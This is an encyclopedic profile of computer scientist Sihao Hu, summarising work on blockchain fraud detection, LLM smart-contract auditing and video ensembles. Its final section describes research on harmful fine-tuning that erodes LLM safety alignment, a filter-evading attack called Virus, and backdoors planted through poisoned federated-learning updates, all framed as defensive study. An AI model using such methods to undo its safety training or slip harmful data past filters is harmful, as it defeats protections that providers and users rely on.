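# Sihao Hu: education, career and research on fraud detection, language-model safety and game-playing agents

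## Education, career and the research group at Georgia Tech

Sihao Hu is a computer scientist who joined the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta in September 2022 to do doctoral research under Ling Liu. Hu's papers are mainly about fraud on blockchains (the shared transaction records behind cryptocurrencies) and large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. Some of the LLM papers test how well the models play games, and others are about ways to keep a model safe after customers retrain it on their own data.

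The bibliography site CSAuthors lists 45 entries from 2020 to 2026 on its page *Sihao Hu*. Eight works appear twice, once as a preprint (a version posted online, usually before peer review) and once in published form, so the page lists 37 distinct works.

### From Zhejiang to Atlanta

Hu graduated from Zhejiang University in China, with Qinming He and Shouling Ji as advisers, according to Hu's personal page, whose newest entries date from about early 2024. The page gives neither the degree nor the year. In October 2018 Hu won the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Contest of the China Collegiate Computing Contest, which had 1,049 competing teams. Hu's earliest listed paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2020 with Zhenguang Liu as co-first author, is about finding rare categories, which are small groups of unusual items in a large dataset. A 2021 paper, written with both advisers, is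 about fraud in a leasing service.

Hu worked at Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce company, in 2020 and 2021, as an intern and as a full-time algorithm engineer. Several of Hu's papers address routine problems in online retail. One is a 2021 preprint on forecasting Alibaba's sales, on which Hu is fifth of six authors. Three more are about predicting click-through rates, the chance that a user will click on an item. The earliest of these, *GIFT*, appeared at the CIKM conference in 2022 and addresses the "cold-start" problem, which is that a new video has almost no click history on which to base a prediction. The latest is a 2024 preprint on which Hu is third of five authors.

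Author order can be a poor guide to Hu's role in a paper. Hu's page on dblp, the standard computer-science bibliography, lists Hu first and Yi Cao second on the preprint of *GIFT*, but reverses the order for the conference version. Hu marks the two as joint first authors. On the click-through paper published in 2023, Hu is listed third but was the corresponding author.

From February to August 2022, Hu was a research assistant to Bingsheng He at the National University of Singapore, where Hu's fraud research shifted to cryptocurrency. That year, Hu, Bingsheng He and three colleagues posted a paper on pump-and-dump schemes, in which organisers drive up the price of a coin and then sell to latecomers. Hu's next project, the fraud-detection model BERT4ETH, spanned the move to Atlanta, with Bingsheng He and Ling Liu both serving as corresponding authors.

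Hu has been a teaching and research assistant at Georgia Tech during the doctorate, and has reviewed papers for conferences including NeurIPS and KDD. The early-2024 page lists Hu's interests as sequence models for blockchain security and recommender systems. Hu's undated profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists one interest, pre-trained language models.

The most recent papers still place Hu at Georgia Tech in Atlanta. *A Multi-Agent Perception-Action Alliance for Efficient Long Video Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists that affiliation in March 2026, as does a June 2026 revision of Hu's survey of game-playing agents. On 21 May 2026, Hu submitted a new version of *MELT* (Hu, Tekin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset paper on high-risk cryptocurrency launches.

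No dissertation, defence notice or later job has been found for Hu. CSAuthors has a category for doctoral theses but lists none by Hu. Georgia Tech announces thesis proposals, such as *PhD Proposal by Yanzhao Wu* (2021), which concerns a co-author of Hu's who was also Liu's student, but no such announcement has been found for Hu. The latest evidence dates from June 2026, near the end of what would be Hu's fourth year, when Hu was probably still a doctoral student. An affiliation printed on a paper is weaker evidence than a university record, since authors often keep the address of the place where they did the work.

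### Ling Liu's laboratory

Liu, who received a doctorate from Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 1993, directs the Distributed Data Intensive Systems Lab (DiSL). Georgia Tech says the lab studies the performance, availability, security, privacy and trustworthiness of large-scale data systems. The lab is much older than its work on language models. Georgia Tech's page *Prof. Dr. Ling Liu* lists projects including a peer-to-peer web crawler, a compact database for linked data and several systems for protecting the privacy of people's locations, and gives the main sponsors as the US National Science Foundation, IBM, Intel and Cisco. Liu is a fellow of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and received its Computer Society's Technical Achievement Award in 2012.

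Hu co-authored four of the five recent publications that Liu selected for the Georgia Tech faculty profile *Ling Liu*, but is the lead author of only one.

Hu's closest collaborator is Tiansheng Huang, who began doctoral study under Liu in August 2022, according to Huang's CV, a month before Hu arrived. Huang had written a master's thesis at South China University of Technology on federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. Fatih Ilhan and Selim Furkan Tekin, also in Liu's group, appear on most of the joint papers from 2023 onwards. Ka-Ho Chow is first author, and Hu second, of two 2024 papers about digital masks that protect photographs against unauthorised facial recognition. Gaowen Liu and Ramana Kompella of Cisco, one of the lab's sponsors, worked with Hu on the game-agent survey and on the journal version of PokéLLMon, a system that plays Pokémon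 battles.

### Who leads which papers

In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the supervisor. Liu is the last author on all the papers below. Who fills the other positions depends closely on the paper's subject.

| Work | Venue | First author | Hu's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4ETH (blockchain fraud) | Web Conference 2023 | Hu | 1st of 6 |
| GPTLens (flaws in smart contracts) | IEEE TPS 2023 | Hu | 1st of 5 |
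| ZipZap (blockchain fraud) | Web Conference 2024 | Hu | 1st of 6 |
| Matching blockchain accounts | ACM TIST 2026 | Hu | 1st of 7 |
| PokéLLMon (Pokémon battles) | ACM TOIT 2026 | Hu | 1st of 5 |
| Lockdown (federated learning) | NeurIPS 2023 | Huang | 2nd of 6 |
| Vaccine (harmful fine-tuning) | NeurIPS 2024 | Huang | 2nd of 3 |
| Lisa (harmful fine-tuning) | NeurIPS 2024 | Huang | 2nd of 5 |
| Booster (harmful fine-tuning) | ICLR 2025, oral | Huang | 2nd of 5 |
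| EENet (efficient inference) | WACV 2024 | Ilhan | 3rd of 12 |
| Transformer pruning | CVPR 2024 | Ilhan | 5th of 6 |
| LLM-TOPLA (ensembles) | EMNLP Findings 2024 | Tekin | 4th of 5 |
| Few-shot ensembles | ACM TIST 2025 | Tekin | 4th of 6 |

Hu leads the blockchain papers. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers share, so that no single owner can secretly rewrite it. Some blockchains, including Ethereum, also store smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically and can hold or move money. Because the transactions are public, a researcher can treat an account's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. BERT4ETH uses this similarity to borrow pre-training from language models. Pre-training is the first, general training of a model on a large body of data, before anyone adapts it to a task.

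The next step is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. Companies sell it as a service. In the conference slides *Booster*, Huang (2025) gives the example of a customer who uploads data to make a chatbot sarcastic, so that it gives a flippant reply to a question about the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. Before release, developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety alignment. A customer's data may include harmful examples, and training on them weakens the alignment. This problem, called harmful fine-tuning, is Huang's main subject. On a personal page, Huang sorts the group's defences by when they act: Vaccine and Booster during alignment, Lisa during the customer's fine-tuning, and Antidote afterwards. Hu is second author of the first three and had no part in Antidote, which Huang wrote with Liu and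 three researchers from Dolby Laboratories, where Huang was an intern in 2024.

Hu also wrote the game papers, which are about LLM agents. In these systems, a language model repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and sees the result. Pokémon battles suit this research because the agent must choose an action each turn and sees its effect on the next.

Hu and Huang often alternate as first and second author. Counting preprints, Hu is second author on seven papers that Huang leads, and Huang is second author on five that Hu leads, including the account-matching paper. IR Anthology's *Sihao Hu* page gives that paper's full author list. *MELT* is an exception, with Tekin as second author and Huang not listed.

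### Efficient inference, pruning and ensembles

Ilhan's papers are about reducing the resources needed to run or adapt neural networks. EENet gives a network several exits, so that easy inputs can leave at an early layer and only hard ones go through every layer. A short paper at the 2023 Web Conference, with Hu as third author, divides a network's computation among a user's device, a nearby server and a distant data centre. The 2024 pruning paper removes parts of a large model to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning.

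Tekin works on ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. An ensemble gains little from members that all make the same mistakes, so LLM-TOPLA and the few-shot paper select members for their diversity. "Pruning" in the few-shot paper's title means removing whole models from the ensemble, whereas Ilhan's pruning means removing parts of a single model.

Tekin also leads H3Fusion, which combines models that developers have separately aligned to be helpful, harmless or honest. Hu is fourth of six authors on the 2024 preprint, and the EACL conference published the paper in 2026. The combined system contains several "experts", and its training includes an added term to control which of them contribute to an answer. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's author page *Tiansheng Huang*, H3Fusion beat the individually aligned models by 11.37% and earlier ensemble methods by 13.77%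 on three benchmark datasets.

The group's video system of March 2026, A4VL, applies the ensemble idea to agents. Its first author is Yichang Xu, and Hu is fifth of nine. A4VL answers multiple-choice questions about videos that can run for more than an hour, where the decisive event may fill only a few frames. Feeding in more frames is slow and can lower accuracy by making the useful ones harder to find.

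Xu and colleagues begin with a pool of eight open models that handle both images and text, and choose three for each type of task. They do this without knowing the right answers. Every model answers the same *K* sample questions, and a model's score is

(1/*K*) Σ *f*(*q*, *r*),

where *f*(*q*, *r*) is the share of models that picked the same option *r* on question *q*. If half the pool chooses option A, each model in that half scores 0.5 on the question. The three highest averages make the team. This rewards agreement, which is only a stand-in for accuracy: a model that is alone in being right loses by it.

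Each of the three agents then previews four random frames and writes a clue about what to look for. The system cuts the video into blocks at scene changes and uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to find the blocks that best match each clue. It draws 16 frames from those blocks for each agent, and each agent gives an answer and a reason. The process ends if all three agree. Otherwise, every agent rates all the answers from 1 to 10, the agent whose answer has the lowest total drops out, and the others revise their clues and try again. This can take at most three rounds. In one example, all three agents began with wrong answers. One then narrowed its clue to a person handling a book, received the frame in which the person slips a brochure between the pages, and answered correctly.

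A4VL came first on all five benchmarks. It scored 72.2% on LongVideoBench, against 66.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 77.2% on Video-MME, against 75.0% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On NeXT-QA, which uses short clips, it beat the best single open model by only about one point, 85.1% to 84.0%. The two commercial models were already old by March 2026. Xu and colleagues show newer ones, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failing on a single example, but did not run them on the benchmarks. They also report that A4VL answered much faster than GPT-4o, which needed more than 150 seconds for an average Video-MME question. A4VL ran on six H200 processors, Nvidia's data-centre chips, so its faster answers were not necessarily cheaper.

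## Fraud detection and blockchain security, 2020 to 2024

### From leasing fraud to cryptocurrency

Hu's first paper on fraud, *Turbo* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), concerns Jimi Store, a Chinese company that leases smart devices online without taking a deposit. Hu is the first of the paper's ten authors. *Turbo* defines a fraudster as a customer who passes the company's checks, pays for one or two lease periods, then stops paying and keeps the goods. The usual defences, blocklists and points-based credit scores, work poorly against stolen identities, so the Turbo system adds evidence from the links between customers.

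Turbo links two customers when their activity logs share something within a set period, such as a device, a Wi-Fi router or a delivery location. Many such links are coincidences, so Turbo gives each one a weight of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of customers who share the item in that period. Links through a busy public Wi-Fi network therefore get little weight. Turbo repeats the calculation for periods from one hour to one day and adds up the weights, which gives more weight to links between customers who share an item close together in time. For example, if four customers use one internet address within an hour and a fifth uses it half an hour later, then counting only a one-hour and a two-hour period, each pair among the four gets 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, while each link to the fifth gets 1/5. In Jimi Store's logs, fraudsters' activity came in bursts around the time of application, and a much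 larger share of their neighbours in the network were also fraudsters.

A graph neural network then assesses each applicant for fraud. Such networks describe each person partly by averaging data from their neighbours. When everyone in a group is linked to everyone else, these averages are nearly the same, so a fraudster looks just like an innocent customer on the same Wi-Fi. Hu and colleagues prove this for one standard design. To fix the problem, they add a learned weight that sets how much of each customer's description comes from that customer's own data.

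The main dataset covered 67,072 customers, 918 of them fraudsters. On the fifth of the data held back for testing, Turbo caught 74.8% of the fraudsters (its recall), and 81.3% of the customers it flagged were fraudsters (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 77.9%. The best rival graph network scored 75.8%, and the best method that didn't use links scored 73.3%, so the links helped, but most of the performance came from customer data. Jimi Store put Turbo into service in July 2019.

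At Alibaba, Hu also worked on *GIFT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022), which uses a different kind of network to pass information from established videos to new ones. It raised the click-through rate on the homepage of Taobao, a shopping app, by 6.82%.

Hu turned to cryptocurrency fraud while in Singapore in 2022, with the paper on pump-and-dump schemes. A pump needs many buyers at the same moment, so organisers recruit them in advance, usually on the messaging app Telegram. They announce the date, time and exchange days ahead but keep the coin secret until the start. Members who pay for a private channel learn the coin's name minutes or hours sooner and can buy cheaply. In August 2021, a channel with more than 300,000 subscribers pumped a coin called NAS. The price peaked within about a minute, and trading reached $27 million in five minutes.

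Pumps happen so fast that detecting one in progress leaves no time to warn anyone. In *Sequence-Based Target Coin Prediction for Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead aimed to rank every coin on the exchange, one hour before the announced time, by its chance of being the target. Hu is the first of five authors on the paper, which appeared at the SIGMOD database conference in 2023.

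The team identified 709 pumps that took place between January 2019 and January 2022 from 4.7 million Telegram messages. Insider activity is visible beforehand, as trading picks up about 57 hours before a pump and the price rises by an average of 9.5% over the 60 hours ending one hour before it. A channel tends to pick coins of similar market value, because the size of its following limits which prices it can move, but it avoids pumping the same coin twice in a row because followers could guess the target. The team's neural network takes the channel's past targets as a sequence and learns, separately for each property of a coin, how much each earlier pump matters. The network has learned little about coins that have never been pumped before, so for these the best version relies on how Telegram users write about the coin.

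The team trained the network on earlier pumps and tested it on later ones. Each of the 200 test cases mixed the pumped coin with about 320 others. The best version ranked the pumped coin first in 27.7% of cases and among the top ten in 62.3%, against 18.9% and 53.7% for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Because the top guess was usually wrong, the ranking is more useful as a watch list than as a warning about one coin. All the cases came from one exchange, Binance, and they cover fewer than 200 separate pumps because several channels often promote the same one.

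### Language models for Ethereum accounts

In *BERT4ETH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat each account's history as a sequence. They argue that networks like the one in Turbo suit Ethereum badly. Researchers usually build such networks by merging all the payments between two accounts into a single link, which loses their order, and links through very popular accounts add noise. BERT4ETH is instead based on BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in missing words.

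To turn an account into a sequence, the system collects all the transactions the account sent or received and sorts them from newest to oldest. Each entry holds the other party's address, the type of account, the direction of payment, the amount and the time. A dummy entry at the front holds the account's own address. For each entry, the model converts every feature into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds the lists together. The entries then pass through a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, which processes each entry using information from all the others. The model uses the output for the dummy entry to represent the whole account.

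Pre-training needs no fraud labels. The system hides 80% of the addresses in a sequence, and the model has to predict them. BERT can compare all of its roughly 30,000 word pieces when it fills a gap, but Ethereum has far too many addresses for that. BERT4ETH has to pick the right address out of a sample of wrong ones. For each hidden address, training tries to make this quantity small:

−log [ exp(*h*·*a*) / (exp(*h*·*a*) + Σ exp(*h*·*b*)) ]

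Here *h* is the model's output at the hidden position, *a* is the embedding of the true address, and the sum runs over the embeddings *b* of the wrong addresses. The quantity shrinks as *h* moves closer to *a* and away from every *b*.

This exercise can be too easy because 48.0% of transactions go to the same recipient as the sender's previous one, so the model can often copy a hidden address from the next entry. Hu and colleagues merge consecutive payments with the same address and direction if they fall within 72 hours, which cuts the repeated share to 14.3%. They also hide 80% of the addresses, compared with the 15% of words that BERT hides, which prevents much of the remaining copying. When they hid only 15%, the F1 score for detecting phishing accounts fell from 0.504 to 0.307, a bigger loss than from removing any other component.

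Popular addresses can also make unrelated users look alike, as when two strangers both trade on Uniswap, a large exchange. The team therefore draws the wrong answers mostly from popular addresses, which stops the model from relying on those addresses.

Phishing accounts collect money from scam victims. The full dataset had 3,220 of them and 594,038 normal accounts. BERT4ETH scored 0.504 with the pre-trained model frozen and only a small classifier trained on top, compared with 0.288 for the best graph method. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the score to 0.652. A version that also processes incoming and outgoing payments separately reached 0.671. It caught 61% of the phishing accounts, and 74% of its warnings were right. Without pre-training, that version scored 0.464. Each score is the best of five runs, so it overstates how well each method typically performs.

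The second test was to find two accounts with the same owner, which can help investigators trace laundered money. On pairs from the Ethereum Name Service, where people register readable names for their accounts, the best version of BERT4ETH ranked the right partner first among 595,373 candidates in 20.1% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the best earlier method. On pairs from the 0.1-ether pool of Tornado Cash, which pools deposits to hide who withdraws what, the figures were 52.0% and 30.4%, but each search had only about 400 candidates and there were only 102 pairs in all. Removing the measures against repetition made little difference to account linking and slightly raised the share of exact matches. Removing the sampling that favours popular addresses had a much larger effect, reducing the basic model's success rate on the name-service pairs from 16.3% to 4.5%.

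*LMAE4Eth* (2025) argues that BERT4ETH learns who deals with whom but overlooks how they transact, because its pre-training task is to predict hidden addresses and not amounts or other financial details. The 2023 results only partly support this. Pre-training does not require the model to predict transaction details, but removing them lowered its phishing score from 0.504 to 0.422, so it does use them.

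BERT4ETH is also hard to scale up, because it stores an embedding for every address. By October 2023 Ethereum had about 250 million addresses. At 128 numbers each, the table alone would hold 32 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. *ZipZap* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shrinks the table by giving rare addresses shorter embeddings. A rare address appears in so few transactions that most of a long embedding would stay close to its random starting values. ZipZap sorts addresses by frequency and divides them into ten groups that account for equal numbers of appearances. The most common group gets 64 numbers per address, each later group gets about 71% as many as the one before, and the rarest gets three. A small matrix for each group then expands its embeddings to 64 numbers.

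ZipZap also shortens pre-training. When an address occurs several times in a sequence, the system keeps one occurrence at random and drops the others, which cuts the average sequence from 34 transactions to 11. This saves time because the computation a Transformer needs to compare entries grows with the square of the sequence length. The layers also share one set of parameters during pre-training. Fine-tuning takes far less time, so ZipZap restores the full sequences and lets the layers differ again at that stage. The full sequences include the timing of repeated payments, which can help reveal fraud.

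| Dataset | Model | Parameters | Time per 500 training batches | Phishing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 314,256 normal accounts | BERT4ETH | 153 million | 42.8 s | 0.655 |
| 314,256 normal accounts | ZipZap | 11.5 million | 22.4 s | 0.670 |
| 938,176 normal accounts | BERT4ETH | 409.6 million | 69.3 s | 0.548 |
| 938,176 normal accounts | ZipZap | 29.8 million | 23.4 s | 0.562 |

Compression on its own slightly lowers accuracy, from 0.655 to 0.649 on the smaller dataset. Dropping repeated transactions more than offsets this loss, because it removes the copying problem that BERT4ETH had only reduced. The gain of about 1.5 points is small, and these scores are also the best of five runs, so the savings are better established. Both models did worse on the larger dataset, which has three times as many normal accounts for the same number of phishing accounts. ZipZap's precision fell from 74% to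 64%. On the full blockchain, where normal accounts outnumber phishing accounts by even more, a larger share of warnings would probably be false. Newer detectors, including the one in *KGBERT4Eth* (2025), are still compared with ZipZap.

### GPTLens and flaws in smart contracts

Mistakes in smart contracts also put money on a blockchain at risk. Developers cannot edit a contract once it is live, so they need to find its flaws beforehand. Traditional tools such as Slither search for patterns that experts have written down. *Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces GPTLens, a system that instead prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 for open-ended descriptions of any flaws. In principle, this approach can cover kinds of flaw that nobody has catalogued.

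The main obstacle is false alarms. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 test by David and colleagues in which GPT-4 found 32 of 73 flaws that attackers had exploited but raised 740 false alarms, so only about 4% of its warnings were right. Some false alarms come from misreading the code. In one case, GPT-4 warned that a function called an outside contract at a dangerous moment, but the line only wrote a log entry. Others describe genuine weaknesses that are too minor or too unprofitable to attract an attacker.

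Asking a language model for a single cautious answer limits false alarms but misses real flaws. The model picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature, each answer is less reliable. A large batch of these varied answers is more likely to include the right one, but it is then difficult to pick out.

GPTLens works in two stages. First, one or more "auditors" (GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7) each list up to three flaws, with the affected function and the reasoning for each. Then a "critic" (GPT-4 at a temperature of 0) scores every proposal for correctness, severity and profitability to an attacker, and the highest-scoring proposal becomes the answer. Commercial recommender systems also gather candidates and then rank them, and the team cites GIFT on this point. Hu's Pokémon agent, PokéLLMon, also chooses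 among several generated answers.

According to the team, a model can correct its own mistakes because checking one claim about one function is easier than searching a whole contract for anything wrong.

One of the test contracts, listed as CVE-2018-19830 in a public database of security flaws, illustrates both stages. It manages a cryptocurrency token. The programmer meant the function UBSexToken to be the constructor, which runs once when the contract is created and records its owner. But the function's name does not match the contract's, so it became an ordinary function that anyone can call at any time. Whoever calls it becomes the owner, resets the token supply and receives a balance equal to that supply.

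The auditor proposed three flaws:

- **The function that sets a spending allowance.** The auditor warned that a spender could act just before a change to the allowance and so obtain more than the owner intended. The critic pointed out that the code requires the owner to set an existing allowance to zero first. It gave 3 for correctness and 0 for both severity and profitability.
- **The function that spends an allowance.** The auditor suggested that an attacker could raise the allowance while a transfer was under way. The critic replied that Ethereum completes each transaction before starting the next, and gave 2, 0 and 0.
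- **UBSexToken.** The auditor noticed the mismatched name and explained that anyone could take over the token. The critic agreed and gave 9 on all three counts.

GPTLens returned the real flaw. The auditor labelled it "unexpected behaviour", while the database lists it as a constructor typo. The team still accepted the answer because it identified the right function and its reasoning was correct.

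The full test used 13 contracts, each with one reported flaw, and three trials per contract. A trial succeeded only if the function, the flaw and the reasoning all matched the report. For comparison, the team selected answers at random and with an "oracle", which always picks the correct answer if an auditor has proposed it.

| Method | Contracts solved at least once (of 13) | Successful trials (of 39) |
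|---|---|---|
| One auditor, one answer (one-stage detection) | 5 (38.5%) | 13 (33.3%) |
| One auditor, three answers, random choice | 6 (46.2%) | 7 (18.0%) |
| One auditor, three answers, critic | 10 (76.9%) | 18 (46.2%) |
| One auditor, three answers, oracle | 10 (76.9%) | 25 (64.1%) |
| Two auditors, three answers each, critic | 9 (69.2%) | 23 (59.0%) |
| Two auditors, three answers each, oracle | 10 (76.9%) | 29 (74.4%) |

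Generating extra answers did not help without a good way to choose among them. Choosing at random succeeded in fewer trials than asking for a single answer. The critic found most of what the oracle could. In the introduction, Hu and colleagues report success on 76.9% of contracts and in 59.0% of trials, but the first figure comes from a version with one auditor and the second from a version with two. No single version with a critic achieved both rates.

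GPTLens was tested on only 13 contracts. With one auditor and a critic, it solved all five that one-stage detection solved, plus five more. If the two methods were equally good, all five differences would favor the same method about one time in 16, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive. Every contract had a known flaw, so the test cannot show how often GPTLens would flag a sound one, even though it is meant to reduce false alarms. GPT-4's training data may also have included descriptions of the flaws, because they became public in 2018 and 2019.

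No method in the table solved the last three contracts, even with two auditors and an oracle. But the team reports elsewhere in the paper that GPT-4 correctly described the flaw in one of them, CVE-2019-15079, as an incorrect constructor name. GPT-4's answers evidently varied a good deal between attempts.

The team soon documented such variation in two 2023 notes on the lab's GitHub page for GPTLens (*git-disl/GPTLens*). On 16 September GPT-4 could easily find the flaw in CVE-2018-19830, the contract described above, but by 28 September it had difficulty. On 26 October the team added that the critic's output also differed from one period to another, even with identical input and a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all randomness. They suspected that OpenAI had updated the model, and they added worked examples to the critic's prompt to steady its scores. Anyone who uses a company's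 hosted model faces this problem, because the company can change the model without notice. It is serious for GPTLens because the critic's scores alone decide which flaw the user sees.

A rival system, *GPTScan*, relies less on the model's judgement by combining GPT with static analysis, in which a conventional program examines code without running it. Hu and colleagues object that the rules for such checks take expert knowledge to write and work only for types of flaw defined in advance. However, a fixed rule always gives the same result on the same code, while the results from GPTLens's critic varied.

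Some later auditing systems keep the critic but add fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model decides whether code is flawed and another explains the cause, then a "ranker" and a "critic" debate which explanation fits best. Work on the problem was still active in December 2025, when *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* cited GPTLens, BERT4ETH and ZipZap. The success rates in the table are for GPT-4 in 2023. The models of 2026 are far stronger, so those rates are a poor guide to what an AI auditor can find today.

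## Defending language models against harmful fine-tuning, from 2023

Before Huang and Hu worked on language-model safety, they studied poisoned training data in federated learning. Devices send a server their changes to a shared model but not their data, so an attacker who controls a few devices can plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally unless an input contains a secret trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose.

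Pruning the parameters that carry a backdoor can remove it from a model trained in one place. In *Lockdown* (NeurIPS 2023), Huang, Hu and colleagues found that pruning works badly in federated learning, because the backdoor's parameters look much like the others. In their defence, each device trains only part of the model. After every round, the device drops the parameters with the smallest values from its part and adds those that its data would change most. Honest devices have little use for the backdoor's parameters, so at the end the server deletes every parameter that too few devices have kept. When the devices held different kinds of data, Lockdown reduced the attack's success rate by 83% and normal accuracy by 2.7%. A rival method, Krum, reduced the success rate by 86.1% but also reduced normal accuracy by 43.6%. Lockdown assumes that most devices are honest.

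### How customer data weakens refusals

A company that sells fine-tuning faces a similar problem when a customer supplies bad data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe this setup in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey they have updated into 2026. The provider aligns the model, runs the customer's training job and hosts the result, while the customer chooses only the data. They think most customers who upload harmful examples do so by accident, but one could do it deliberately, draw harmful answers from the provider's own servers and then hold the provider liable. A good defence keeps the model safe without making it worse at the customer's task.

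The group measures safety by the harmful score, the share of a model's answers to unsafe prompts that a classifier judges harmful. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an aligned Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples, its harmful score was 34.6%. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the score rose to 49.1% but accuracy on the reviews stayed at 95.3%, so a provider who checked only the customer's task would not notice the problem.

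The survey describes two changes in the model's loss, a measure of error. Loss rises on the alignment data, which means the model is forgetting how to refuse. It falls on harmful examples, including ones the model has never seen, so what the model learns from a few harmful answers carries over to others.

OpenAI and Google both filter the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, but the classifier the group tested missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. In January 2025 the group released Virus, an attack that can get harmful data past such filters. Repeating the whole alignment process after each fine-tuning job would be expensive and could undo what the customer paid for.

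The experiments for Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, which Huang led and Hu co-authored, use open models of at most nine billion parameters and take both harmful and safe answers from the public dataset BeaverTails. They also use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training small added matrices instead of the original parameters.

### Preparing the model in advance

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) trace the forgetting to changes in the model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They ran the alignment examples through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured how much these numbers changed. The more harmful data the customer's set contained, the more the numbers changed. The team suspects that the changed numbers no longer represent the input correctly.

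Vaccine disturbs the representations on purpose during alignment, so that the model learns to refuse anyway. It solves this problem:

min over *w* of [ max over ‖*ε*‖ ≤ *ρ* of (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*w*, *ε*; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) ]

Here *w* is the model's parameters, *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the *N* unsafe prompts and their safe answers, *L* is the loss, and *ε* is a disturbance added to the output of every layer. The inner part finds the disturbance that raises the loss the most, with a total size of at most *ρ*. The outer part adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low despite that disturbance.

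Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so Vaccine treats the loss as linear near the current point. The worst disturbance for layer *l* is then *ρgₗ*/‖*g*‖, where *gₗ* is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output and *g* combines the gradients for all layers. Each training step therefore takes two passes through the model, one to compute the disturbance and one to update the parameters with it in place.

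The team fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of them harmful. Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 55.2% to 48.2%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.8%. The harmful score fell by 9.8 points when 5% of the data was harmful, but by only 3.4 points at 20%. Vaccine also lowered the score by about six points on both Opt-2.7B and Vicuna-7B. Random noise worked less well than the calculated disturbance. At one noise level, accuracy dropped to 73.8% and the harmful score was still 56.0%.

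Alignment takes about twice as long with Vaccine (0.73 seconds per step, up from 0.37) and needs slightly more memory, but the provider aligns the model only once, however many customers fine-tune it. The model is still far from safe, because it answers almost half of unsafe prompts harmfully.

### Reminding the model during fine-tuning

Vaccine protects a model less as the customer's fine-tuning job gets longer. The Lisa paper reports that after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, the harmful score was 52.7% with Vaccine and 51.6% with no defence.

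Lisa instead acts during the customer's fine-tuning job. The first version alternates between blocks of training steps on the provider's alignment data and on the customer's data. Splitting each 1,000 steps equally between the two reduced the harmful score from 51.6% to 46.0%. But the provider has to spend computation on the alignment steps in every job, and with only 100 of them per 1,000, the score was 48.4%. Huang and colleagues found that the model's weights changed too much during each block, so it lost what it had learned in the other.

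They added a penalty for moving away from the point where the previous turn ended, which makes the training "lazy" and gives Lisa its name. If *f* is the loss on the alignment data and *u* the loss on the customer's data, the two turns are:

- alignment turn: find the *w* that minimises *f*(*w*) + (*ρ*/2)‖*w* − *wₜ*‖²
- customer turn: find the *w* that minimises *u*(*w*) + (*ρ*/2)‖*w* − *w̃ₜ₊₁*‖²

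In these formulas, *wₜ* is the model at the end of the last customer turn, *w̃ₜ₊₁* is the model at the end of the alignment turn that just finished, and *ρ* sets the strength of the penalty. The team proves that, under standard assumptions, the process converges if *ρ* is large enough.

With 100 alignment steps for every 900 customer steps, Lisa reduced the harmful score to 40.2% while accuracy on the film reviews stayed at about 95%. The penalty alone made the model even safer, with an average harmful score of 32.5% across different shares of harmful data, but average accuracy fell to 87.0% because the model could hardly move from its starting point.

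Lisa can reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. When customers' data consisted of school mathematics problems, Lisa reduced Llama2-7B's harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8%, but the share of problems the model solved also fell, from 22.1% to 17.9%. That share fell from 6.6% to 2.4% for Opt-2.7B and rose from 24.3% to 28.0% for Mistral-7B. Lisa adds 8.3% to the training time of every fine-tuning job and uses about 3 gigabytes more memory.

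Lisa and Vaccine also work together. On the film-review task with 10% harmful data, the combination scored 32.3%, although Vaccine alone had not helped.

### Rehearsing the attack

In the Booster paper, Huang, Hu and three colleagues turn to the other change inside the model, the ease with which it learns from harmful examples. They assume that the provider has a set of such examples and can use it to rehearse an attack during alignment. Booster minimises

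*f*(*w*) + *λ* [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − *α*∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖) ]

where *f* is again the loss on the alignment data and *h* is the loss on the provider's harmful examples. The second *h* is the harmful loss after one simulated training step of length *α*, taken in the direction that lowers it fastest. The difference in brackets is therefore how much the model would learn from that step, and *λ* sets how heavily this counts. Booster makes the harmful loss hard to reduce, but doesn't try to make it high.

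The exact calculation would require second derivatives, which take a great deal of computation for a model of this size. Booster leaves them out and computes three gradients per step: one on the alignment data, one on the harmful examples, and one on the same harmful examples after the simulated step.

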